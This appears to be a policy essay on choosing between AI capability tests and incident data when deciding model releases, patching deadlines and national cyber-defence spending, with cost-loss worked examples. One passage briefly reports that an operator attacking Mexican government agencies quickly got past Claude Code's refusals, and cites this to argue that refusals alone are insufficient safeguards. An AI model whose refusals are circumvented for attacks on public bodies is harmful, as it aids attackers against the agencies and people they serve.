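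The UK government acted early. On April 16, ministers wrote to companies, citing AISI's analysis of Mythos (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, the NCSC told organizations to prepare for a wave of updates that would fix decades of neglected flaws. AISI's test gave the right general warning, but it did not identify the tool the attackers would choose, because that autumn they mostly used cheaper models than Mythos.

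People who prefer incident data reply that false alarms misdirect budgets. For example, language models' skill at writing phishing emails caused no visible surge in reported phishing in 2023. If ministers had responded to each new benchmark record with an expensive program, they would have wasted money and made later warnings less credible. Incident data also shows where money is needed. Constantin reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began with attacks on public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote-access services. A company that bought a special defense against AI without securing those entry points would have misjudged the threat.

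The cost-loss rule determines how many false alarms are acceptable. If the threshold is 4 percent, protection breaks even on average when 24 out of 25 warnings are false, but if it is 40 percent, only 15 out of 25 can be false. Policymakers can therefore act on early and unreliable evidence when the response is cheap and easy to reverse, but need stronger evidence when it is expensive or permanent. The following three decisions differ in cost and reversibility.

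#### Model release

Assessments of a new model have to start with capability tests, because there can be no incidents involving the model until someone outside the company has used it. Waiting for incident data would mean releasing the model first. That may be tolerable for a model on the company's own servers, which the company can restrict or withdraw, but it is much more dangerous for an open-weight model, because the company can't recall the copies.

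Incident data is still useful for choosing safeguards. The operator who attacked Mexican government agencies quickly got past Claude Code's refusals, which suggests that a company shouldn't rely on refusals alone. Once a company has released a model to a small group of approved users, records of misuse can also help it decide whether to admit more people.

A false alarm delays access for legitimate users, including defenders who could have used the model to find flaws. The delay can do a lot of harm if attackers already have something equally good. Restricting the new model also prevents little harm if a freely available one can already do the same work. The gap between the new model and the best freely available one is therefore more relevant than the new model's score.

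#### Patching deadlines

A patch is an update that fixes a weakness. An organization that installs patches within hours may have to pay staff to work at night and risk breaking its own systems, but waiting gives attackers more time to develop an exploit.

The cost-loss rule applies to each delay. Suppose installing a patch today costs £5,000 more than installing it next week, and a break-in would cost £1 million. Patching today is worthwhile if waiting would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.5 percentage points. Waiting may well raise it that much for a server that anyone on the internet can reach, but probably won't for an isolated machine in a locked room.

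Capability tests are good evidence for how short patching deadlines should be, because they measure how quickly and cheaply an agent can turn a published weakness into a working exploit. By the time incident data shows that attackers have become faster, some organizations have already been attacked. Records of what attackers are using and where they get in are a better guide to which systems to patch first, because a model may be able to exploit thousands of weaknesses that no criminal has exploited, and no company can patch everything within hours.

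A patching deadline that is too short or too long is fairly easy to correct. If a 24-hour deadline causes many outages and prevents few break-ins, an agency can relax it the following quarter. It was therefore reasonable for the NCSC to ask, on the evidence of one test, that internet-facing systems be patched within hours, though that test would not have justified the same deadline for every machine a company owns.

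#### National spending

National programs are slower and harder to reverse. A government may need years to replace the old computers in its hospitals or water systems, so it can't wait for attacks to show that the replacement was necessary. The NCSC had assessed by June that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If that forecast is right, a replacement program that begins after 2028 will be too late.

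Incident counts would be a bad basis for the total budget. If the Treasury had tied spending to the number of nationally significant incidents, it would have more than doubled the budget after the 2025 count and cut it by 60 percent after the 2026 count, just as AI-assisted attacks were rising.

Total losses are a more stable basis for judging this spending, though still a crude one. Cyberattacks cost UK organizations £14.7 billion each year, so the government's £130 million of AI defense programs would pay for themselves by reducing one year's losses by about 0.9 percent. That threshold is low, but the comparison doesn't show that these programs would meet it, or that the same money wouldn't prevent more harm if spent on ordinary security.

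Benchmark scores don't show which defenses work. Incident data can help, for instance by showing whether organizations with newer systems suffer fewer break-ins than similar organizations with old ones. A government could start with measures that reduce both ordinary and AI-assisted attacks, such as replacing systems that no longer receive updates. For defenses that are useful only against advanced AI, it could release money in stages, as cyber-range tests with active defenders and investigations of real attacks show whether those defenses are needed.
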